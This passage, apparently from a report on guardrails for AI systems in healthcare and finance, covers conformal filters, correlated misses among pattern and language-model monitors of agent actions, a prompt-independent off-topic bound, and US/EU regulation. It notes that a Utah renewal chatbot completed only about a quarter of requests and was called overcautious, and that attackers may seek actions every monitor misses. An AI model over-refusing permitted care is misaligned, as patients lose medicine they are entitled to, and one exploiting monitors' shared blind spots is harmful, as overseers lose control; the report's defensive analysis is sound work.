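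Using a newer model does not remove the problem. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) included GPT-6 Luna among its models. At a 95% target, the filter kept 11% to 43% of claims, and only 17% to 60% of answers had any claims left. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest figure, on a set of real search queries.

Readers see only the answers that are not empty, and the error rate among those can be higher than the target. The overall success rate is

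(share of empty answers) + (share of other answers) × (success rate among those).

If 80% of answers are empty and 85% of the rest are fully supported, the overall rate, counting empty answers as supported, is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 97%. The system meets a 95% target, but 15% of its non-empty answers contain an unsupported claim. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, 89% to 96% of non-empty answers were fully supported. A buyer should ask for this figure and the share of answers that are empty.

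The better the scores separate true claims from false ones, the fewer true claims the filter has to delete to meet the same target. Rehman and Yeh scored claims by how similar they were to retrieved documents, which can give a wrong dose a high score because a sentence about 2,000 mg is very similar to one about 1,000 mg. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to judge whether one text follows from another scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. No filter can add a fact that the original answer left out, so Chen and colleagues also measured whether a filtered answer still contained enough information to answer the question.

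### When new cases stop resembling the old ones

Exchangeability can fail even if the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only the model's temperature and its quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory). Their conformal method returns a set of possible answers that should include the right one at least 90% of the time. They ran eight small models at a low temperature with strong quantization, and set the method's thresholds either under those settings or under eleven others.

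| Benchmark | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90% | 64% | 51% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91% | 83% | 79% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90% | 86% | 83% |

For example, suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.8, and the calibrated rule keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the rule keeps both. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 0.06 and 0.94, so the rule excludes the right answer.

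One correction is to calibrate under every setting the system might use and adopt the most cautious threshold. This brought coverage back to the target in nearly all tests, but made the lists of possible answers longer. Mixing examples from all the settings did not work, and coverage on MMLU-Pro was still only 69%.

These corrections protect only against settings someone has included, and an organisation may not know that anything has changed. Yang (2026) reports in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that requests for Claude Opus 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was the response field that names the model. The clinic should log this field and recalibrate when it changes.

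The guarantee can also fail when the subject changes. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) calibrated 16 open models on one of 17 exam subjects and tested them on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. With a 90% target, every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several missed the target on more than half of the pairs, though sometimes only narrowly.

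Their correction trains a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones, then gives more weight to the old prompts that most resemble new ones. This raised the median coverage of every model and made the answer sets only modestly larger. It requires a batch of new prompts but no labels for them. However, the proven coverage is 90% minus a term that depends on how much the scores differ between old and new cases, and nobody can measure that difference without labelled new cases.

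Reweighting also reduces the effective number of calibration examples, which is (the sum of *w*)² / (the sum of *w*²) for weights *w*. Suppose a clinic calibrated on 99 questions, nine of them about children, and then opens a children's ward. If those nine each have a weight of 10 and the other 90 each have a weight of 0.1, the effective number is about 11.

The overall error rate can change even if each group's error rate stays the same, because the groups' shares can shift. In the kidney example, if the share of questions about kidney patients grows from 10% to 30%, the overall error rate doubles from 10% to 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 55% = 20%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three corrections. Two use a classifier to estimate which group a case belongs to, and apply the estimates either case by case or averaged over a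 batch. Their proofs assume that the estimates are right on average. The third compares each new case with the most similar old ones and needs no group labels, but it has no such proof.

They tested the third correction on detecting false answers from Llama-3-8B, using 100 mixtures of trivia and school mathematics questions. The share of false answers detected stayed close to the target across the mixtures, but varied much more with the standard method. It would be simpler for the clinic to set a separate threshold for kidney patients, since it already knows who they are.

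### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Organisations often stack several checks and multiply their miss rates. As with two translations of the same rule, this is valid only if the errors are independent. In general, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates and φ is the correlation between the misses. For two checks that each miss 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09φ. Both miss 1% of wrong outputs if their errors are independent, and 4.6% if the correlation is 0.4. If the errors coincide, both miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing.

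Yang measured such correlations on 1,119 proposed agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One check was a program with 174 text patterns, and four others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Missed separately | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

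Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers, ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate of one layer). For the two judges, this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. A judge from another company did not clearly do better. Some actions are probably hard for every judge, and this explained 32% to 62% of the correlation, depending on how Yang measured difficulty.

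The near-perfect figure for the patterns and the judge needs some caution because formal tests did not establish that their errors were independent. For some pairs, the data were compatible with anything from a negative association to a strong positive one. On one set of 129 actions, no pair of patterns and a judge let anything through, but for a test of that size the upper limit on the error rate is still 2.3%. Even a check that is independent of the others can catch little, and the patterns missed 53% of actions involving cloud services and other systems they were not written for.

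A layer's own accuracy is also a poor guide to what it adds. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the program's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for human review as misses, but they caught none of the bad actions that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of bad actions but caught a few that the judges had missed. It is more useful for a buyer to know which errors a new layer catches that the existing ones miss.

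The way a study counts referrals to human review can distort these figures. One judge referred 47 of the 560 cases. It missed 1.4% of bad actions if every referral counts as a catch, and 9.8% if nobody reviews the referrals. Changing the counting method reversed five of the study's conclusions. A clinic should count a referral as a catch only if its pharmacist then finds the error.

### A bound that holds for any prompt

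All the rates so far are averages over a set of cases, but an attacker chooses which case to try. A worst-case claim has to hold for every prompt, including prompts nobody has thought of yet.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtain a claim of this kind for off-topic answers. Their method, VALID, uses two models. The main model *L* reads the prompt *x* and writes an answer *y*. A much smaller guide model *G* has learned only from text on the permitted topic and never sees the prompt. The software accepts the answer only if

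*L*(*y* given *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*),

where *N* is the answer's length in tokens and *k* sets how strict the test is. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to *T* times, after which the system declines to answer.

The bound follows quickly. In one attempt, the system returns *y* only if the main model writes it and it passes the test. If *y* fails the test, the probability is zero, and if it passes, the probability is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). Over *T* attempts, it is at most

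*T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*).

The prompt does not appear in this expression, so no wording can push the probability above it.

Suppose *k* is 5, which allows a factor of 32 per token, and *T* is 1. If the guide gives the tokens in a ten-token answer about tax fraud an average probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound is (32/1,000)^10, or about 1 in 10^15. If the guide gives each token in a ten-token medical answer a probability of 1 in 20, the bound is (32/20)^10, which is above 1 and so has no effect.

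The medical test used Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide trained on questions and answers about medical research. Off-topic answers came from a general question set. The researchers measured accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, and counted a question as right only if the model chose the correct verdict and the system would also accept the correct written answer.

| Highest probability of any off-topic test answer | PubMedQA score |
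|---|---|
| No bound | 73.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 47.7% |

At 1 in 100,000, the system also rejected 15% of proper medical answers. The paper suggests a bound of about 1 in a billion for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year from the test set. That bound lies between the two bounded rows, so it would probably reduce accuracy a good deal.

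The bound also applies only to each off-topic answer separately, not to the total probability of giving one. If there are a million possible off-topic answers and each has a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, the limits add up to 10, which doesn't restrict the total because a probability can't exceed 1. Nobody can list every off-topic answer, so the researchers verified the limits only on a finite test set.

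VALID is not designed to catch on-topic errors. The guide may be unable to distinguish "take with food" from "do not take with food", and both would pass. Because it does not see the prompt, it can also accept an answer that fits the topic but not the question. In the paper's example, a tax chatbot might answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. VALID could therefore help a clinic stop people from using its assistant for unrelated purposes, but the clinic would still need other checks on the medical content.

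### What an attacker can cost

Amer and colleagues show why a low average error rate does not limit the damage from attacks. Let α be the probability that a request comes from an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker then obtains a forbidden output that the guard passes, and λ the smallest loss from such an output. (This α is unrelated to the conformal error target.) If no request produces a negative loss, the expected loss per request is at least

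α × σ × λ,

whatever the guard's average error.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed, and each success costs at least £100,000. The expected loss is at least 0.0001 × 0.5 × £100,000 = £5 per request, or £5 million per million requests. A test on 3,000 requests from ordinary traffic could easily miss this risk, because there is a 74% chance that the sample contains no attacks.

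The three quantities are assumptions, and σ is especially hard to estimate because a security team can measure how often its own attacks succeed, but the next attacker may be better. If the guard is sound, σ is zero for every attacker, but one attacker's failures do not show that the guard is sound. Yang did not test attackers who adapt to the checks, and warns that even two layers with nearly independent errors may not stop someone who looks for actions that both miss.

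The clinic can reduce the loss in two ways. An exact monitor on the prescription function brings σ to zero for prescriptions that break the three rules, as long as its data are correct and nothing bypasses it. A cap on the number of tablets per renewal would lower λ for fraudulent prescriptions that follow the rules.

Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about the meaning of a text specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use, and the kind of attacker the guardrail should withstand. The clinic could replace "never give misleading advice" with a requirement that at most 1 in 1,000 answers to ordinary patient messages be misleading, and set a separate limit for people who try to manipulate the assistant. A random sample of 3,000 answers, none of them misleading, would be enough to support the first requirement, but the second must be tested by people who are trying to break the system.

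## Getting a guarded system accepted in healthcare

A clinic that has estimated how many errors get past its guardrails must still satisfy medical regulators. They usually start from what the software does and who acts on its output, rather than from an error rate. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, while the states license the people who prescribe. An AI assistant that prepares prescriptions can fall under both.

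### The FDA's four criteria

US law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. This guidance, issued on 29 January, supersedes a version from 6 January, which had replaced guidance from 2022. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 text argued it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. The new guidance isn't binding, so a developer can take another approach that satisfies the law.

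Software falls outside the device definition only if it meets all four criteria.

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
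4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Suppose a doctor at the clinic approves every renewal the assistant drafts. The assistant meets the first criterion, because the FDA treats a single laboratory result, such as a kidney test, as medical information. Readings from a continuous glucose monitor would count as a pattern, and software that analysed them would be a device.

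Under the second criterion, the agency expects verified reference material with no important omissions. A passage that gives the clinic's general dose limit but leaves out the exception for kidney patients does not meet this expectation.

The third criterion is harder to meet because a draft renewal names one drug at one dose, and software that gives a specific treatment output fails it. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular approved antibiotic for a doctor to consider. A routine renewal may well fit this policy, but the clinic would then be relying on the FDA's enforcement choices, which the agency can change more easily than Congress can change the statute.

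The exclusion covers only recommendations to professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, although the FDA does not enforce the rules for every such product. The agency assesses each function separately, so a function that advises patients could be a device even if the clinic's drafting tool is not.

### What rules and citations contribute

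A rule layer helps most with the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends telling the professional what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its method works, and how well it performed in validation studies. For each patient, the output should also show the relevant facts and note any that are missing.

Two of the agency's examples show that whether software counts as a device can depend on the sources it gives the doctor. In both, the software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved treatments for a doctor, in one case for cancer and in the other for depression. The cancer software identifies the full study reports, the studies that best match the patient, and the warnings on each drug's label, so it is not a device. The depression software counts as a device because it provides neither the full reports nor the closest matches.

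The clinic's dose check could supply this kind of explanation automatically. Next to a blocked draft, it could show that the daily total is 1,500 mg, that the limit is 1,000 mg because of a kidney test on 3 March, and that the limit comes from section 4 of the current guideline. If the record contained no recent test, the check could show that too. The doctor can check each item without knowing how a language model works.

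The clinic's third rule also resembles one of the agency's examples. The agency lists alerts about drug allergies and interactions as software outside the device definition, provided that they use current labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources.

The language model is harder to explain. In another FDA example, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The algorithm counts as a device because its developer does not adequately disclose its inputs, details of its training and validation data, or the variables that most influenced each recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who reviewed the 6 January version in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), noted that it did not specifically mention artificial intelligence. The current text includes "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer should summarise. A clinic therefore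 cannot satisfy the recommendation by documenting its three rules but not the model that writes the drafts.

### What the exclusion leaves untested

Meeting the four criteria does not show that software is accurate. The guidance sets no minimum accuracy, and software outside the device definition does not need the agency's clearance before a clinic uses it. A clinician can review a real citation and still be misled. For example, the 2,000 mg limit could have misled the pharmacist because it was quoted without its exception for kidney patients.

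The fourth criterion also depends on people using the opportunity to review. The FDA discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. This bias can lead someone to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the software gave no warning. The agency considers the risk greater under time pressure, so it does not accept that software for urgent decisions can meet the criterion. Time may be just as short in routine work, for example when a doctor has 200 renewals to approve before lunch.

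### Utah's renewal pilot

Utah has approved systems that are meant to act without a doctor's prior approval. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain state rules for one company under a temporary agreement. According to its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office sends proposals to outside reviewers, asks for a demonstration version that it can attack, and collects the test cases from the company's own red-teaming.

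The first agreement on prescriptions took effect in January 2026 and covers renewals by the company Doctronic. Doctronic told the state that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Deseret News (2026). That is weak evidence of how well the system handles renewals, because planning treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a medicine.

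Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system can renew a prescription from a licensed provider for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The patient chooses from about 190 medicines, including drugs for diabetes and blood pressure, and pays $4 (Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), from a healthcare newsletter). The chatbot asks about medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to one of the company's doctors.

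A program can exactly enforce the medicine list, the renewal periods and the ban on controlled substances, but not rules about side effects or allergies when the patient is the only source of that information. In its May 2026 *Policy Memorandum*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. In its *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board, the state later listed "improved EHR [electronic health record] and continuity of care requirements" among its changes to the pilot. It also reported that one drug had been removed from the medicine list.

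### What the renewal pilot has found

Doctronic has publicly reported 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the 97% figure. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review a recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When the first doctor did not approve, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

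If only the rejected renewals get a second opinion, the agreement rate can rise but not fall. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor would approve 91 and the second would accept about six of the other nine, for a total of about 97. If a second doctor also reviewed the 91 and rejected 9% of them, both doctors would approve only about 83 of the 100. The 91% is therefore the better measure of how often a single doctor agrees with the system. The State of Utah adds that doctors agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. Neither kind of agreement shows that patients did well, because two doctors who see the same incomplete history can make the same mistake.

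About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no report of a serious safety incident. The company's analyses rated the risk from the system's disagreements with doctors as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. An outside red team had found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, but the office judged that the guardrails substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users. That judgment leaves open the risk from attackers. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

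From January to September 2026, patients made 2,317 refill requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. Nonalgorithmic takes these figures from a report by the public radio station KUER, based on data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. The state describes the system as generally overcautious, "which is good". Caution is good for safety, but its downside depends on how quickly the patients whose requests the AI did not complete got their medicine. The completion figure does not show how many of those patients the system could properly have served.

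In March, eleven members of the medical licensing board asked Utah to halt the pilot, because medicines renewed automatically can have side effects or interact with other drugs. The board's head said he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state declined to halt the pilot in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), pointing out that a licensed physician was still reviewing every decision. Physician review addresses the objection for the first stage of the pilot but not for the stages in which the system acts alone.

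Doctronic's executives consider the service part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. But the FDA's exclusion for professional decision support does not cover a chatbot that deals directly with patients, so another company could not safely assume that the FDA would allow its service too.

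### Nolla Health and the acne list

In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health's AI system issue first prescriptions, not just renewals, but only from a short list of topical acne treatments. Review by doctors then loosens in three stages, as described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The table compares these stages with Doctronic's.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
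|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 medicines | Issue new prescriptions for a few topical acne treatments |
| A doctor approves each one first | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 requests in each group | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | Random sample of about 10% | Weekly sample |

The 10% sample comes from a law firm's summary, Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

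Nolla's list is an exact guard of the simplest kind, because a program can compare each prescription with it. The list can't catch a wrong diagnosis, since a prescription will still be on the list if the system mistakes another skin condition for acne. But the worst result of a wrong cream is usually much milder than that of a wrong heart medicine, so the list also limits the loss from each error.

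These patient numbers are too small to establish that errors are very rare. By the earlier rule of 3/*n*, a first stage with no errors in 100 patients would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 3%, and 500 patients without an error would lower it to 0.6%. Doctronic's 250 requests, if free of errors, would give a limit of 1.2% for a group of medicines as a whole. If those requests were spread evenly over ten medicines, each medicine would have only 25, and its limit would be about 11%. Even if all 2,317 requests so far had counted, no more than nine groups could have reached 250.

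The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla 12 months of relief from certain rules but does not endorse or approve its technology. Nolla may not suggest otherwise in its advertising. Its terms of service may not exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's outputs. All parties must agree in writing to any amendment to the safety protocol, so Nolla alone cannot add a stronger drug to the list.

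The liability clause matters because the earlier contract drew criticism on this point. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, called Doctronic's accountability for injuries from prescribing errors murky. Utah has since listed clearer liability terms among its changes to the Doctronic pilot.

### Hard stops that depend on a judgement

In a third Utah pilot, a company called Legion renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system cannot change doses or prescribe controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must also hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

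The department calls these handovers "hard stops", but some can be more reliable than others. Software can enforce the ban on antipsychotics with a list, and a button can make a patient's request for a person just as reliable. The stop for pregnancy depends on the patient giving a truthful and up-to-date answer. Detecting suicidality or mania in what a patient writes requires a classifier, a language model or a questionnaire, and each will miss some cases. The system can reliably hand over only the cases it detects, so a regulator should ask for a measured miss rate for every stop of this kind.

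### What Utah may count as human review

On 24 November 2026, the Utah office and a state legislator published draft language for a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises the draft, which sorts clinical AI into systems that assist a clinician, systems that act first under an approved written protocol, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. Only systems that assist a clinician could operate without a special agreement with the state.

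Review is meaningful if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and can change or reject it. Review does not count if it covers only a sample of outputs, happens after the output reaches the patient, or confirms only that a form is complete. It also does not count if the output goes ahead unless a clinician stops it, or if the reviewer is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge the output properly.

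Under this definition, only the first stages of the Nolla and Doctronic pilots would include meaningful review. The clinic's assistant would qualify as assistive if a doctor really examined each draft. A rule layer could help by showing the doctor the values and limits, but the doctor would still need to examine drafts that had passed all three rules.

The draft also affects whoever writes the guardrails. If a system acts before a clinician reviews it, anyone with the practical ability to "configure, direct, constrain, or disable" it could face a malpractice claim as a health care provider would. Nonalgorithmic notes that the text does not rule out treating a hospital this way. A clinic that sets its own dose limits and blocking rules would be in a similar position. The office describes the draft as "not set in stone".

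### Devices built on language models

A company whose product is not covered by the FDA's exclusion needs evidence for the device itself. In October 2023, the FDA said it had authorised no device powered by a large language model. A buyer who hears of a newer clearance can look it up, because the agency publishes a summary of the tests behind most of its clearances. The summary also shows the intended use, which may be much narrower than the use the vendor advertises.

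The German system Prof. Valmed obtained EU certification in 2025 as a class IIb medical device, the second-highest risk class. It uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions based on documents retrieved from a curated medical collection. EU law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest class, so a hospital has to ask the manufacturer of a class IIb product for the clinical evidence. Great Britain also accepts EU-certified devices under transitional rules, so a product can be sold there without a separate British assessment.

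### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. This includes most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Article 15 requires such a system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, but doesn't set a figure. The provider must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the instructions must state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

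The choice of metric therefore matters. For example, ARc achieved 99% soundness but 15% recall on the same benchmark. The Act also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. A monitor that sends a draft to the pharmacist whenever data are missing is one such plan.

Software that only carries out rules written by people is not an AI system under the Act. A clinic can't use this exclusion for the renewal assistant, because a language model still writes the drafts.

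As adopted, the Act applies these requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 as part of a wider package of amendments, so a manufacturer should check the amended text before setting its schedule.

### Alerts that clinicians override

Hospitals have used rule-based drug alerts for decades, and many clinicians dismiss them. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 medication alerts in US outpatient care. Clinicians overrode 53% of them, and reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate.

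The average combines two different problems. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts, and reviewers judged 92% of those overrides appropriate, so most of the alerts were a distraction. Clinicians also overrode 78% of alerts about dosing for patients with poor kidney function, but reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. By these figures, roughly two-thirds of the kidney alerts ended in a decision that the reviewers considered wrong.

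If anyone can dismiss the warning from the clinic's kidney rule with a click, the patient could still receive the wrong dose, even when the rule is correct, the data complete and the solver exact. The clinic could require a second professional to approve an override of that rule and record a reason. For allergies, more blocking would only add to the alerts that clinicians have learned to ignore, so the clinic should first improve its data, for instance by recording a mild stomach upset separately from a true allergy.

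False alarms may also affect who wins in court. In an experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, but the share fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A record of a guardrail's false alarms could therefore help a clinician explain an override, although one mock case about a scan is weak evidence for how a jury would treat a prescription.

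### When a tested system changes

In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers had designed it to give scripted replies, and a randomised trial with 700 women had found that it reduced concerns about weight and shape. The company that ran the chatbot later added generative features. Users then reported that Tessa had recommended counting calories and losing weight, which can be dangerous for people with an eating disorder.

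The trial's result applied to the scripted version, whose scripts amounted to a list of permitted replies. The update let the chatbot write replies that nobody had approved. A clinic can face the same problem if a vendor replaces the forms in its renewal assistant with free conversation. Under an agreement like Nolla's, a change that departed from the safety protocol would need the state's signature first. Without such an agreement, the clinic has to write that condition into its contract with the vendor.

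## Getting a guarded system accepted in finance

A US bank that wanted to use a guarded assistant would once have started with its regulators' guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from a wrong or misused model. Since April 2026, that guidance has covered neither a purely deterministic rule layer nor a language model. The bank's legal duties to customers have not changed, and a rule layer can meet some of them much more easily than others.

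### What the 2026 guidance leaves out

On 17 April 2026, the three main US banking agencies replaced their 2011 model-risk guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, describes the new scope in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software that doesn't apply such theories. The guidance separately excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

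Suppose a bank builds an assistant that answers customers' questions and can propose a transfer. The guidance doesn't cover the language model, nor does it cover a cap of $5,000 a day on transfers to one recipient, because the cap is not a model. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the guidance still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it probably covers a small classifier that scores messages for signs of fraud. If the bank replaced the classifier with a language model that judged the messages, the check would fall outside the guidance, even if it missed more fraud.

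A tool that falls outside the guidance is not automatically approved. Sullivan & Cromwell add that a bank should use its general risk management to choose controls for these tools. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks still have to deal with the risks of generative AI.

The guidance is also not enforceable. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, states in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) that supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports dropping a framework that did not fit language models but describes the lack of a replacement as a risk.

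The agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July 2026, the consultancy CRA (2026) still described it as planned.

### What examiners may ask

By June 2026, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, then gave its examiners a framework for these questions. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, so the framework also covers ordinary chatbots.

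The framework suggests classifying a system by the possible consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's (2026) example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A vendor therefore can't expect an easy examination just because its product runs on rules.

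Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks, but the framework does show what evidence might help. A bank may document what a system can do, which data and tools it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For the bank's assistant, a proof about the transfer cap would help with the rare events, but only alongside evidence that no transfer can bypass the cap.

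State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Banks that buy their guardrails should also watch the guidance on suppliers that federal agencies proposed in September (Federal Reserve, 2026, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*).

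### Explaining a refusal of credit

US lenders must give a rejected applicant the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or missed a qualifying score. In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders using complex algorithms have the same duty. The duty comes from the regulation, so it applies even if the circulars are withdrawn.

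A rule layer can meet this duty when a rule makes the decision. Suppose the bank refuses every applicant whose debt payments exceed 43% of income. If an applicant's figure is 47%, a program can put both numbers in the refusal letter, and the stated reason is certain to be the real one.

If a statistical model makes the decision, constrained decoding can limit the refusal letter to reasons supplied by the scoring software. Whether those reasons determined the score depends on the method that produced them. If a language model makes the decision, its explanation is also generated text, and a validator can check the facts in it but not whether they caused the refusal.

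A rule can also be the source of the legal problem, and a perfect monitor would then enforce that rule on every application. In 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. One allegation was that its "knockout rule" created a risk of unlawful discrimination by automatically refusing applicants who lacked at least a green card.

### Advice, supervision and records

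Since June 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest has governed brokers' recommendations to retail customers, in place of FINRA's suitability rule. A broker needs a reasonable basis to believe a recommendation is in the customer's best interest. In 2023, the SEC proposed special rules on conflicts of interest in predictive technology but withdrew them in June 2025, so the general duties apply to AI.

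A program can check that a product is on the approved list, that the customer's profile is less than a year old and that her recorded risk tolerance is high enough. A recommendation could pass all three checks for a customer with a recorded investment horizon of ten years, even if she has just told the assistant that she needs the money for a house deposit in March. The checks can rule out some bad recommendations, but a recommendation that passes them may still lack a reasonable basis.

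FINRA said in a 2024 notice that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. One of these rules requires communications to be fair and balanced. A validator can block the phrase "guaranteed return", but deciding whether an answer understates a risk takes judgement. FINRA also requires firms to supervise their business. *Control 2.12*, an unofficial compliance guide, reports that FINRA expects human oversight of customer interactions that use AI, and the guide advises against using fully autonomous agents for them.

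Record keeping is the duty that software can meet most completely. SEC rules require brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years. The firm has to store each answer when the assistant gives it, because the same model may write something different when asked again. It should also store the model version and the result of every check. As with prescriptions, someone has to compare the log with what customers received.

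Claims about guardrails carry legal risk. In March 2024, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false statements about their use of AI. A firm that has proved only that its system enforces a transfer cap should not advertise "provably correct advice".

### Hard limits before a trade

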